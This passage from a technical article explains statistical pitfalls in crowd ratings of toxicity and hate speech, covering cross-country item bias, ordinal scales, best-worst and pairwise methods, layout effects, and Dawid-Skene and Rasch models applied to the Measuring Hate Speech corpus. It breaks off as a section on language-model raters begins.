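
$$\ln\frac{p_{ig}}{1-p_{ig}} = a_i - s_g + d_{ig}$$

where $a_i$ is the comment's toxicity, $s_g$ is how much the group generally needs before it calls anything toxic, and $d_{ig}$ is any extra reaction of that group to that comment. A group with a high $s_g$ therefore calls fewer comments toxic. In this invented case, two countries rate three comments:

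| Comment | Called toxic in country A | Called toxic in country B | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's a stupid argument, but go on" | 40% | 60% | 0.81 |
| A jibe about someone's driving | 30% | 50% | 0.85 |
| A remark with a word that is an insult only in B | 10% | 60% | 2.60 |

The first two gaps are nearly equal, so a general difference of about 0.83 explains both. That difference alone would raise the third comment's rate from 10% to only about 20%, so the observed 60% shows differential functioning. This conclusion assumes that the first two comments are anchors, meaning items that both groups read alike. Without anchors, the general difference cannot be separated from differences on particular items, because adding the same number to $s_g$ and to every $d_{ig}$ leaves all the predictions unchanged.

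Choosing anchors is partly circular, because finding the items that work differently across groups requires already knowing some that work alike. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026), which examines American survey questions about child-rearing, selects anchors on theoretical grounds and by testing whether they behave alike across racial groups. Where no question is clearly neutral, it uses questions on other subjects as anchors. Even testing becomes hard with many countries. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) covers 1,378 questions in 155 countries and uses only a rough screen, which flags a question in any region where the answers correlate very weakly, or in the wrong direction, with people's overall position. The main published analyses of D3CODE and CREHate include neither kind of test.

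Anchors can identify the third comment as unusual, but they cannot explain the general gap of 0.83, because three different causes would produce the same table. People in B may be more hurt by rudeness, which is a difference in values. The local word for "toxic" may be milder, closer to "impolite", which is a difference in meaning. Or people in B may tick labels more readily, whatever the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the remedies differ. If people hold different values, developers might build models that respect them. If people understand a word such as "helpful" differently, as informative, supportive or practical, developers should rewrite the question.

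Davani and colleagues gave half of their participants a definition of "extremely offensive". If regional differences in ratings had arisen mainly because people understood "offensive" differently, the definition should have removed most of them. The test statistic for regional differences fell only from 18.95 to 15.22. This suggests that differences in understanding were a minor cause, but the definition covered only the top of the scale, and many participants were probably reading English as a second language.

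People in different regions also seem to have used the option "I do not understand this message" differently. Those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose it for 6% of comments, and those in other regions for 2% to 4%. The gap probably reflects how ready people are to admit confusion, since it would be odd if Americans understood English comments less well than people in China or Egypt. Davani and colleagues left these answers out of their other analyses, so more guesses may have stayed in the data from some regions.

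Lee and colleagues examined posts that countries had rated differently to find out why. Two of the researchers classified 400 of these posts and attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity, especially sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjectivity, such as strong feelings about a divisive topic. Disagreements due to ambiguity are mostly about what a post means, while those due to subjectivity are mostly about values. The two researchers' initial agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.56, and they inferred other people's reasons from the text alone. They also did not compare these posts with ones that divided people within a single country, where sarcasm also causes disagreement.

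## Rating scales: unequal steps and changes of format

Two people can react to a comment in the same way and still rate it differently, because each has to decide which answer on the form best matches that reaction. Developers then turn the answers into numbers and average them, so the score depends partly on which answers the form offers and which numbers the developers assign to them.

### What averaging assumes

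Suppose ten people rate two comments as not toxic, toxic or very toxic, coded 0, 1 and 2. All ten call the first comment toxic, so it averages 1.0. Six call the second not toxic and four call it very toxic, so it averages 0.8 and looks milder. But the labels are only ordered, which doesn't mean "very toxic" is exactly twice as bad as "toxic". Coding "very toxic" as 3 would keep the same order, but the second comment would then average 1.2 and look worse.

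The three labels form an ordinal scale, which has an order but no fixed distances. Averaging treats it as an interval scale, on which every step is the same size. This is normal practice. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) looked at articles that mentioned Likert scales (answer scales that run from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7) in three psychology journals. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the numbers as evenly spaced.

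The choice of numbers doesn't always affect which of two comments gets the higher average. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, give a condition under which it doesn't. If, at every step below the top of the scale, a smaller share of raters gave one comment that answer or a lower one, that comment gets the higher average under any increasing set of numbers. In the example, 0% of raters put the first comment at "not toxic", against 60% for the second, but 100% put the first at "toxic" or below, again against 60%. The first comment has the smaller share at one step and the larger share at the next, so which comment gets the higher average depends on the numbers chosen.

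### The ordered-probit model

A researcher can avoid choosing numbers by modelling how the answers come about. The ordered-probit model assumes that raters' reactions to item $i$ lie on a continuous latent scale and follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Thresholds $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots$ divide the scale into the categories on the form, and a rater ticks the category that contains their reaction. The probability of category $k$ is

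$$P(k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_k-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_{k-1}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. The lowest category has no lower limit and the highest has no upper one, so a five-point scale needs four thresholds. The gaps between them can differ, which is how the model allows for unequal steps. The latent scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researcher has to fix two values, for example by placing the first two thresholds at 0 and 1.

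With those thresholds on a three-point scale, four invented comments get these ratings:

| Comment | Latent mean | Standard deviation | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 2.0 | 2.0 | 15.9% | 15.0% | 69.1% | 2.53 |
| Agreed | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.0% | 5.5% | 94.5% | 2.95 |
| Agreed, harsher | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0% | 2.3% | 97.7% | 2.98 |
| Agreed, milder | 1.06 | 0.5 | 1.7% | 43.5% | 54.8% | 2.53 |

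For the disputed comment, the threshold at 0 lies one standard deviation below the mean, and 15.9% of a normal distribution falls below that point. The threshold at 1 lies half a standard deviation below the mean, and 30.9% of reactions fall below it. The average rating is therefore $3 - 0.159 - 0.309 = 2.53$. The agreed comment has a lower latent mean but a higher average rating of 2.95.

The other rows produce two more kinds of error. The disputed and harsher comments have the same latent mean, but their averages differ by 0.44, which is a false alarm. The disputed and milder comments have the same average, although their latent means are almost a full unit apart, which is a miss. A figure in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* shows all three errors with groups that differ in both mean and spread. More raters wouldn't help, because the table already gives the averages for an unlimited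 crowd. Liddell and Kruschke also found that averaging several ordinal measures doesn't remove the errors.

The reversal in this example, however, comes from reactions that the form can't record. Under the model, raters who gave the disputed comment a 3 had an average reaction of 3.0, while those who gave the agreed comment a 3 averaged only 1.9. Unequal steps are not the cause. The agreed comment has the smaller share of raters both at 1 and at 2 or below, so by Kaiser and Lepinteur's condition it would score higher under any numbering of the three answers.

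In principle, one can calculate the latent mean from the percentages. For the disputed comment, 15.9% and 30.9% correspond to −1.0 and −0.5 standard deviations. The thresholds are 1 apart, so 1 is half a standard deviation, which gives a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 2. For the agreed comment, only about one rater in 6,000 would choose the lowest answer. With ten raters nobody would, and one could not tell from the ratings whether the mean was high or the spread was small.

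The standard version of the model gives every item the same spread, which makes it usable with few raters. But if all items share the same spread and thresholds, the average rating always rises with the latent mean, so both rank the items in the same order. A developer who fitted the standard model to these comments would not have corrected the reversal.

### The case for ordinal models

Ordinal models may detect differences that averages miss. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, fitted ordered-probit models to people's ratings of computer-written text, then used the estimates to simulate experiments comparing two text-generating systems. They varied the number of texts, the number of ratings per text and the size of the true difference. The ordinal analysis was always more likely than a linear one to find the difference, and it did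 about as well with 50 texts as the linear analysis did with 100. The gain was largest for small differences and noisy ratings.

The simulation favours the ordinal model, because Howcroft and Rieser generated the ratings from a model of the same form. Real ratings will fit it less well, so in practice the ordinal model probably reduces the number of texts needed by less than half. Howcroft and Rieser also found that in the original datasets, nine of twelve differences between systems were smaller than three quarters of the average distance between thresholds. With 100 texts and three ratings each, a study would need the ordinal model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, unless its ratings were unusually consistent.

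Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, argue for using ordinal regression in research on human–computer interaction. They examined 94 papers from the field's main conference in 2024 and counted 594 analyses of ordinal data, ten of which used cumulative link models, the family that includes ordered probit. Many researchers chose tests that seem safe because they don't require a normal distribution, but some of these tests still assume equal steps between ratings. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, used 61 times, subtracts one rating from another before ranking the differences. It therefore ranks a change from 1 to 3 above a change from 4 to 5, although an ordinal scale doesn't show which change is larger.

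Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, object to averaging on economic grounds. They treat a rating as an estimate of utility, the benefit a rater gets from a text, and show that rounding utility to a whole number can reverse a preference even when the steps are equal. Suppose a rater's utility runs from 0 to 5 and they always round up. One chatbot gives two answers worth 2.9 each, which the rater scores 3 and 3. Another gives answers worth 2.1 and 3.1, which the rater scores 3 and 4. The first chatbot has the higher average utility (2.9 versus 2.6) but the lower average rating (3.0 versus 3.5).

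Rounding moves each rating by less than one point, so it can reverse only differences smaller than a point. Differences between a new system and its predecessor are often that small. Across hundreds of varied answers, though, the rounding errors in two similar systems' ratings should be similar and mostly cancel when the systems are compared.

Their objection to combining different people's ratings is harder to answer. A rater who uses all of a 100-point scale has ten times as much influence on the ranking as one who stays between 45 and 55. They argue that averaging is safe if all raters agree on the best and worst possible outcomes and give them the same two scores. Developers can arrange this for translation by showing raters a correct and an incorrect version, but there is no single best story or best joke to show.

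Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also tested the usual method on stories by several sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. They expected five results, mainly that people would prefer larger models to smaller ones. Average ratings on a five-point scale confirmed two. All five appeared when raters read a sample from each of two systems and estimated how likely they were to prefer one system to the other. This method changed both the answer format and what raters judged, from single stories to whole systems, so the experiment can't show how much of the failure was due to the scale.

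### The defence of averaging

Defenders of averaging reply with simulations going back to the 1930s, which found that common tests based on averages give nearly correct error rates even when the data are coarse or skewed. More recently, *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales* found that such tests have distinct advantages over tests based on ranks. They lost only a little power compared with continuous measurements, and the paper suggests using samples about 25% larger to make up for it. This doesn't contradict Howcroft and Rieser, since averages can do better than ranks but worse than an ordinal model, which keeps information that ranks discard.

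These simulations mostly test whether a method detects a difference between average ratings, and don't test whether that difference reflects one in the construct. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) separates the two issues and points out that statistical methods rarely assume anything about the level of measurement as such. On this view, researchers should check whether an analysis's assumptions are plausible for their data rather than rule out averages merely because a scale is ordinal.

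Some researchers defend averages only for questionnaires that add up the answers to several questions. Syiem and Velloso report that this is still disputed, but that researchers largely agree that answers to a single question shouldn't be treated as evenly spaced. A crowd mean combines many people's answers to a single question, so this defence doesn't apply to it.

The strongest objection to the ordinal alternative is that latent means also depend on an assumption. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) examined surveys in which people call themselves very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. They showed that the standard models can't establish which of two groups is happier on average unless both have exactly the same variance on the latent scale. Otherwise, some transformation of that scale fits the answers equally well but reverses the result.

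Replacing each latent reaction $s$ to the invented comments with $-e^{-s}$ keeps all the reactions in the same order but stretches the low end of the scale and compresses the high end. The thresholds move from 0 and 1 to −1 and −0.37, but every percentage in the table stays the same. The mean of the new scores is $-e^{-\mu+\sigma^2/2}$, which is −1.00 for the disputed comment and −0.19 for the agreed one. The agreed comment now has the higher latent mean, matching its higher average rating. The claim that averaging got the order wrong therefore depended on assuming that the latent reactions were normally distributed, which no number of three-point ratings can confirm.

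Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that such reversals are possible only if the variable under study, such as income, has different effects at different points of the happiness distribution. They derive a simple test for whether a reversal is possible. In crowd ratings, the comments at risk are those that divide people, with many answers at both ends of the scale.

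Kaiser and Lepinteur measured how often uneven steps could change a study's results. In their experiment, people used wellbeing scales in only mildly uneven steps. They then reproduced 1,601 regressions from 72 economics papers on wellbeing. About 20% of the results changed sign under some rescaling no more uneven than their experiment made plausible, and about 60% did so if any increasing set of numbers was allowed. But roughly 94% of the estimates originally significant at the 0.1% level remained significant at the 5% level under every rescaling.

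Comparisons of effect size were less robust. The estimated effect of unemployment relative to that of income could vary tenfold under plausible rescalings. For toxicity, this means that when two comments' scores differ widely, the higher-scoring one is probably more toxic, but there is little support for claiming that it is twice as toxic. The steps between "not toxic", "toxic" and "very toxic" may also be less even than those on a life satisfaction scale.

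### Best-worst scaling

Another way to avoid the spacing problem is to change the task. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's main experiment, which produced the 37% figure for changed answers on repeated terms, compared a nine-point scale with best-worst scaling. In the latter, workers saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. Those two choices settle the order of five of the six pairs, all except the middle two. Each term appeared in eight sets of four, and ten workers judged each set. A term's score is the share of its 80 appearances in which workers chose it as most positive, minus the share in which they chose it as most negative.

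Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected the same number of answers with each method, split them into random halves and correlated the rankings from the two halves:

| Terms | Number | Best-worst scaling | Nine-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with an adverb such as "very" | 724 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Negative phrases with a negator | 326 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
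| Positive phrases with a negator | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

The choice of method hardly matters for most terms, but it makes a large difference for phrases such as "not hurt" and "nothing wrong". These phrases are all mildly positive, and that similarity by itself lowers reliability. A numerical scale seems to add another difficulty, because people have to decide whether the absence of something bad is good or neutral. Ratings of these phrases had a standard deviation of 1.17, compared with 0.81 for all terms.

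The two methods also ordered these 83 phrases differently, with a correlation of −0.05. Noise alone doesn't explain this. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the full sets of answers have reliabilities of about 0.88 and 0.29, so two measures of the same quality should correlate at about $\sqrt{0.88 \times 0.29} = 0.51$. Best-worst scaling was more repeatable here, but the experiment had no outside standard to show that its order was correct.

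Best-worst scaling matched the reliability of ten ratings per term with 30% as many answers, but each answer may take longer. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which a best-worst judgement took about 4.5 times as long as a category label. If that ratio held for sentiment ratings, best-worst scaling would take $0.30 \times 4.5 = 1.35$ times as much of the workers' time to reach the same reliability.

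### Pairwise comparison

Comparing two items at a time is simpler and has a clear statistical advantage. In the notation of the first section, the difference between one rater's reactions to items $i$ and $j$ is

$$X_{ir}-X_{jr} = (a_i-a_j) + (v_{ir}-v_{jr}) + (e_{ir}-e_{jr})$$

Differences in severity between raters no longer count toward the variance, as in the consistency form of the intraclass correlation, so the items' share of the variance in the invented example rises from 0.33 to 0.40.

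Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error*, combined comparisons with the Elo system, which chess players use for their ratings. Every item starts at zero. If items A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected result for A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

After a comparison, A's rating changes by $k(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if they chose B, and $k$ sets how fast ratings move. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With $k=32$ and both items at zero, the item the rater picks rises to 16 and the other falls to −16. The ratings change little when the rater picks an item that was already rated much higher than the other.

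The researchers simulated 512 items and 100 raters, and tested comparisons against a majority vote of three raters per item. Comparisons did better the more the simulated raters differed in how much toxicity they needed before saying yes. When only the ambiguity of the items varied, the two methods performed equally well for the same number of tasks, and comparisons did better as more of them were made. Much of that advantage therefore came from extra work, although the researchers also report that additional votes per item bring smaller gains. Their experiment with people, on 41 Twitter conversations about climate change, tested how many comparisons are necessary, not whether the results are more accurate.

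The simulation also gave comparisons an advantage they wouldn't have in practice. An item was truly positive if it was above the average of the set, and the Elo method labels an item positive if its rating is above zero, which is always the average rating. In a collection where one comment in twenty is toxic, the same rule would label far more than one in twenty toxic, and it would label some comments toxic even if all of them were polite.

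Comparisons put items in order but set no absolute level, and best-worst scores share this limitation. If Kiritchenko and Mohammad had added a thousand insults to their list, the scores of the existing terms would have risen without any change in what people thought of those terms. Reward models trained on pairs of answers usually predict each choice from the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Such a model can learn which of two dangerous answers is less bad without learning that both are unacceptable.

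Comparisons can also hide rare but severe failures. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that people may prefer one system's answers more than half the time and still prefer the other system overall, because the first occasionally fails catastrophically. Developers can restore an absolute level by including reference items of known quality, or by asking separately whether each item is acceptable. Both methods require someone to decide what counts as acceptable, which brings back the differences in strictness that comparisons had removed.

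### Sliders and categories

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales, which avoid rounding. Han and colleagues tested whether such scales also make ratings more consistent. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the sentiment of 100 product reviews using seven labelled categories, a slider, or a blank line on which they clicked a position. Each format also had a second version with separate scales for positive and negative feelings. Every review got ten ratings in each format.

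The slider and the seven categories both had an intraclass correlation of 0.74 for a single rating, compared with 0.64 for the blank line. Using separate scales for positive and negative feelings lowered the figure to between 0.60 and 0.65 for the slider and the categories, but barely changed it for the blank line. Mean ratings from the slider and from the categories each had a correlation of 0.88 with the number of stars the reviewers themselves had given. The slider was the fastest format, and its single ratings came closest to a ranking the team had built from repeated best-worst judgements.

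Finer divisions of the scale made ratings quicker but no more repeatable. A slider's starting position may also influence the answer. When Han and colleagues had raters use the slider to score replies in a conversation, the raters' scores correlated with one another at only about 0.3. Changing what was rated thus mattered more than any change of format in the study.

### Wording, order and layout

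Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes to a question alter the answers. People respond differently when asked whether the government should forbid cigarette advertisements than when asked whether it should allow them, and opinion questions are more sensitive to wording than factual ones. Instructions also affect crowd ratings. Howcroft and Rieser's data included one set of computer-written texts rated twice under different instructions, and the raters given more detailed instructions agreed with one another more.

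Earlier items can also affect a rating. One of the Estonian raters told Gailit and colleagues about tending to score a text as less subjective after several highly subjective ones in a row. Averaging across raters reduces this effect because each rater saw the texts in a different random order. If all raters had seen the same order, the effect would have stayed in the mean.

The clearest evidence on layout comes from *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023). The researchers randomly assigned 917 Americans to one of five versions of a task in which each person labelled up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Every version used the same definitions and the same 3,000 tweets, and three people labelled each tweet in each version.

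| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Raters ticked the fewest labels when both labels were on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common because it takes the fewest clicks. In the last two versions, raters worked through one label and then the other, and they applied each label more often when it came first. Tiredness in the second half may explain this.

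Some of the smaller gaps could be chance. Kern and colleagues report a test statistic of 5.9 for the 1.4-point difference in hate speech between the two-screen versions. An ordinary comparison of two percentages from samples of this size gives about 2.1, even without accounting for each person labelling up to 50 tweets. If the percentage of tweets called offensive varies across raters with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two groups of 180 would have a standard error of 1.6 points. The seven-point gap between one screen and two is well beyond what chance would produce at that level of variation.

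The direction of the effect may not carry over to other studies. Kern and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which raters called 40.0% of tweets offensive when both labels were on one screen, and 34% to 35% when the labels were on separate screens. In that experiment too, raters chose the hate speech label more often when it came first (46.6% against 39.3%).

Kern and colleagues then trained separate classifiers on the labels from each layout, using BERT, a language model from 2018. For offensive language, the classifier trained on one-screen labels had the lowest balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets), at 0.77 against 0.79 to 0.80 for the others. But classifiers did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from another. If layouts had strongly changed which tweets people found hateful, a classifier should have done better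 on its own layout. The results fit better with the explanation that layouts mostly changed how readily people ticked a box and how carefully they worked.

The classifiers' predictions also differed less between layouts than the labels did. For hate speech, alpha ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 between the majority labels from different layouts, and from 0.75 to 0.84 between the classifiers' predictions. Two groups of three people would often disagree even with identical screens, so part of the difference between the labels is noise, which training on thousands of tweets averages out.

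Presentation has little effect when items are clear-cut. *Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?* (2024) compared several layouts for explaining a classifier's decision and found that none changed people's ratings of the sentences more than the others. The sentences contained familiar hateful terms, and one participant said the language made the answer very obvious.

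Language models that serve as raters are sensitive to the form of the task too. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets under twelve designs. The designs varied in whether the model judged two qualities together, saw tweets singly or in batches of six, and had to state its confidence. The median kappa was 0.91 when a model repeated the task under the same design and 0.76 between designs. Batches of six lowered the share of offensive labels by 5.9 percentage points, and asking for confidence raised it by 2.3 points.

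When language models did the labelling, the share of tweets labelled offensive had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points across the six designs that did not ask for confidence. For human raters, it was 3.3 points across five layouts. The figures for hate speech were 5.1 and 2.7. Each human share averages about 180 people, whose individual reactions to a layout partly cancel out, while each model is a single rater. The difference therefore doesn't show that a language model is more easily swayed than a person. No person worked with more than one layout, so the comparable figure for an individual is unknown.

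Judging both qualities together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7 points. Reiter and colleagues therefore advise researchers to try at least two reasonable designs on the model they intend to use. The margin of error on the share of offensive tweets is ±1.5 points from sampling alone, but ±12.8 points when the choice of design and model is included.

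## Statistical models that separate raters from items

Ratings contain some evidence of which raters are strict and which are careless. A rater who calls a comment toxic only when nearly everyone else does probably has a strict definition of toxicity, and one whose answers are unrelated to anyone else's is probably clicking at random. Statistical models use these patterns to estimate each rater's habits and adjust the item scores for them. The adjustment is less accurate when the model's assumption about why raters differ is wrong.

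### One true class and a table of errors

The best-known model of this kind is from Dawid and Skene (1979), whose *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* estimated how often each observer made mistakes in patient records when the patients' true answers were unknown. The model assumes each item has one true class and gives each rater an error table, which lists the probability of each answer for each true class. For example, a rater might label as toxic 60% of the comments that truly are toxic and 1% of those that aren't.

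The problem is circular, because the true classes would reveal the error rates, and the error rates would help to find the true classes. The solution, as documentation from the crowdsourcing platform Toloka sets out, is to alternate between two steps. The first estimates the probability that an item belongs to class $c$:

$$P(c \mid \text{ratings}) = \frac{p_c \prod_r e_r(y_r \mid c)}{\sum_{c'} p_{c'} \prod_r e_r(y_r \mid c')}$$

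Here $p_c$ is the share of all items in class $c$, and $e_r(y_r \mid c)$ is the probability that rater $r$ gives the answer $y_r$ when the true class is $c$. The second step recalculates every rater's table as if the first step's class probabilities were the truth. Programs can start from the majority vote and repeat the two steps until the figures barely change.

Weighting votes by each rater's estimated error rate can improve on a majority vote. Suppose half of all comments are toxic and raters err independently. One rater who errs 5% of the time calls a comment toxic, and three who err 30% of the time call it not toxic. The probability of these votes is $0.95 \times 0.3^3 = 0.026$ if the comment is toxic and $0.05 \times 0.7^3 = 0.017$ if it is not. The comment therefore has a 60% probability of being toxic, although three of the four raters called it not toxic.

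The same calculation counts a consistent minority view as error. Suppose ten raters judge 100 comments and never contradict themselves. All ten call 30 comments toxic and 50 not toxic. The other 20 are jokes about religion, which three devout raters always call toxic and the other seven never do. The majority vote puts the jokes in the non-toxic class, which then has 70 comments. The seven raters therefore have no errors, and the three have an error rate of 20 in 70, or 29%, on non-toxic comments. With these error rates, the calculation gives the jokes, the only comments on which the raters disagree, zero probability of being toxic, and further rounds change nothing.

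The ratings contradict this description of the three raters, because the model assumes that raters make their errors independently within each true class. Three independent raters who each err 29% of the time would all be wrong on about $70 \times 0.286^3 = 1.6$ comments, but these three were all "wrong" on 20. The labels and error tables alone don't show this, but a developer could discover it by checking which raters err on the same items.

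### From exams to the many-facet Rasch model

An error table also doesn't distinguish a mild insult from a death threat, because both belong to the class "toxic". Item response theory replaces the classes with a continuous scale. Psychologists developed it for exams, where the chance of a right answer depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of applying it to crowd ratings. Some researchers treat the raters as the students and estimate their expertise. Others treat the texts as the students, so each text gets a score and each rater gets parameters that describe how they judge.

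The many-facet Rasch model is of the second kind. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the basic version in 1960, and John Linacre added a term for the judge in the late 1980s. In the notation of the first section, with $q$ for the question and $k$ for the answer category, the model is

$$\ln\frac{P_{iqr}(k)}{P_{iqr}(k-1)} = \theta_i - \delta_q - s_r - \tau_{qk}$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater $r$ chooses answer $k$ over the answer just below it. The item score $\theta_i$ is the comment's position on the latent scale, for example how hateful it is. The question difficulty $\delta_q$ is high when only extreme comments would get a yes, as when the question is whether a comment calls for genocide. The severity $s_r$ is higher for raters who need a more extreme comment before giving a high rating. The threshold $\tau_{qk}$ is the extra amount needed for that step, such as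 from "agree" to "strongly agree". As in the ordered-probit model, the steps can be unequal.

Suppose a comment has a score of 1, and the question has a difficulty of 0.5 and a threshold of 0. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds are $1 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.73$. For a severe rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are $1 - 0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, a probability of 0.38. The two raters will give different answers 56% of the time, even though neither is careless and both follow the model exactly.

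The adjustment matters most when different people rate different comments. If half of a comment's raters say yes, the log-odds of a yes are zero, so the comment's score equals the raters' severity. That score is 0 for a comment rated by the lenient group and 1.5 for one rated by the severe group. The two comments have the same mean rating, but the second scores higher because its raters are less likely to say yes to any given comment.

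To estimate raters' severity, researchers have to link raters through shared items. If two groups judged entirely different sets of comments, nobody could tell whether a difference in their ratings came from severity or from the comments.

The equation has no term for a rater's personal view of a particular comment, so personal views and occasion noise both end up in the randomness around the predicted probability. In the invented example from the first section, severity accounts for 0.5 of the 2.0 units of variance that don't come from the item. Removing it completely raises the reliability of a mean of four ratings only from 0.67 to 0.73.

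### The Measuring Hate Speech project

A project at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the model on a large scale. *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) presents the full collection of 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, rated by 11,143 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States.

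The team first defined a scale running from support for a group, through neutral speech, hostility and dehumanisation, to calls for genocide. They then split the judgement into ten questions. Nine were about qualities such as disrespect, insult, humiliation and incitement to violence, and the tenth was whether the comment was hate speech. Each person rated 26 comments. Twenty were ordinary comments, each rated by four people, and six came from a set of 70 reference comments shared across the whole crowd. The overlap connected all the raters in one network, with at most six steps between any two points.

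The estimated difficulties followed the planned order, from −2.62 for negative sentiment to 2.22 for violence and 3.11 for genocide. Part of this order is logically necessary, since a call for genocide is also a call for violence. The reference comments were a harder test. Their average scores rose with the intended level, but the scores for hostility and dehumanisation were close, as were those for violence and genocide. Kennedy and colleagues suggest they may need to merge these levels.

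The comment scores had a reliability of 0.94. Kennedy and colleagues argue that the model makes agreement between raters unnecessary as a test of quality, because a severe rater and a lenient one should disagree. They say each rater only needs to interpret the questions consistently. This is right for differences in severity, but raters also disagree for other reasons.

They then trained classifiers to predict the score from a comment's text. The best were built on RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, and their predictions correlated at about 0.84 with the scores based on human ratings. One version predicted the score directly. Another took the rater's severity as an extra input, predicted the answer to each question and used the Rasch model to convert the answers to a score, so that a user could see which answers produced a high score. The two did about equally well. Perspective's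 toxicity score correlated at 0.66 with the scale, but its developers had not trained it for this purpose, and detecting toxicity hardly requires distinguishing supportive comments from neutral ones.

### What the 94% depends on

A reliability of 0.94 seems hard to reconcile with another result from the same project. Sachdeva and colleagues found a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 for every question in its original form. If a single rating had a reliability of 0.5, the Spearman–Brown formula would give 0.80 for the mean of four raters. Only the use of ten questions could raise the reliability further.

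However, ten answers from one person about one comment are not ten independent opinions, since a halo effect can influence them all. Suppose, in the invented example with severity removed, that a rater's personal view (0.8) affects all ten answers equally, while noise (0.7) is fresh for each answer. The reliability of four raters' combined answers is then

$$\frac{1.0}{1.0 + 0.8/4 + 0.7/40} = 0.82$$

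A model that treats the 40 answers as independent divides the whole 1.5 by 40, which gives an estimated reliability of 0.96. The many-facet model assumes this independence. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that a "rater bundle" model, which accounts for the connection between one person's answers, would estimate reliability more accurately.

The choice of comments also raises reliability. Hate speech makes up less than 1% of online comments, so the team sampled the whole range, from supportive to violent. If the comments on an ordinary website had a quarter of the real variance and the same error variance, a reliability of 0.94 would fall to 0.80.

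The team also excluded 24% of raters in a first round and, after further checks, 31.6% in total, leaving 7,619. Many of those excluded were clearly careless. Every batch of 26 comments had at least six that mentioned a social group, but a cluster of raters reported a group in only one, which let them skip most of the questions.

Another rule, based on a statistic called infit, is less clear-cut. Infit compares how far a rater's answers depart from the model's predictions with how far chance should make them depart. The expected value is 1, and the team removed raters above 1.9 or below 0.37. A high value can mean that a rater clicked randomly, but it can also mean that they consistently judged certain comments differently from the crowd. Removing either kind of rater raises reliability. The team also removed raters with extreme severity, although the model's purpose is to adjust for severity.

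The public version is smaller than the original. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*, it has 135,556 sets of ratings for 39,565 comments, an average of 3.4 per comment. Ordinary comments have fewer, because the reference comments account for a large share of the ratings. The card suggests treating scores above 0.5 as approximately hate speech. The scores have a standard deviation of about 2.1, so even a reliability of 0.94 implies a standard error of about 0.5. A comment with a score of 0.7 is therefore too close to the threshold to classify with confidence.

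All the raters were in one country, and over 80% identified as White. Kennedy and colleagues say that a Rasch scale keeps its meaning when other people do the rating. This is a property of the model, and it holds for new raters only if they put the comments in the same order. Kennedy and colleagues expect that using the scale in other English-speaking countries will require a broader theory of hate speech.

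### Language models on the human scale

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, August 2026) had nine language models answer the same ten questions about 5,990 of the comments. The models ranged from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to Meta's much older Llama 3.3 70B.

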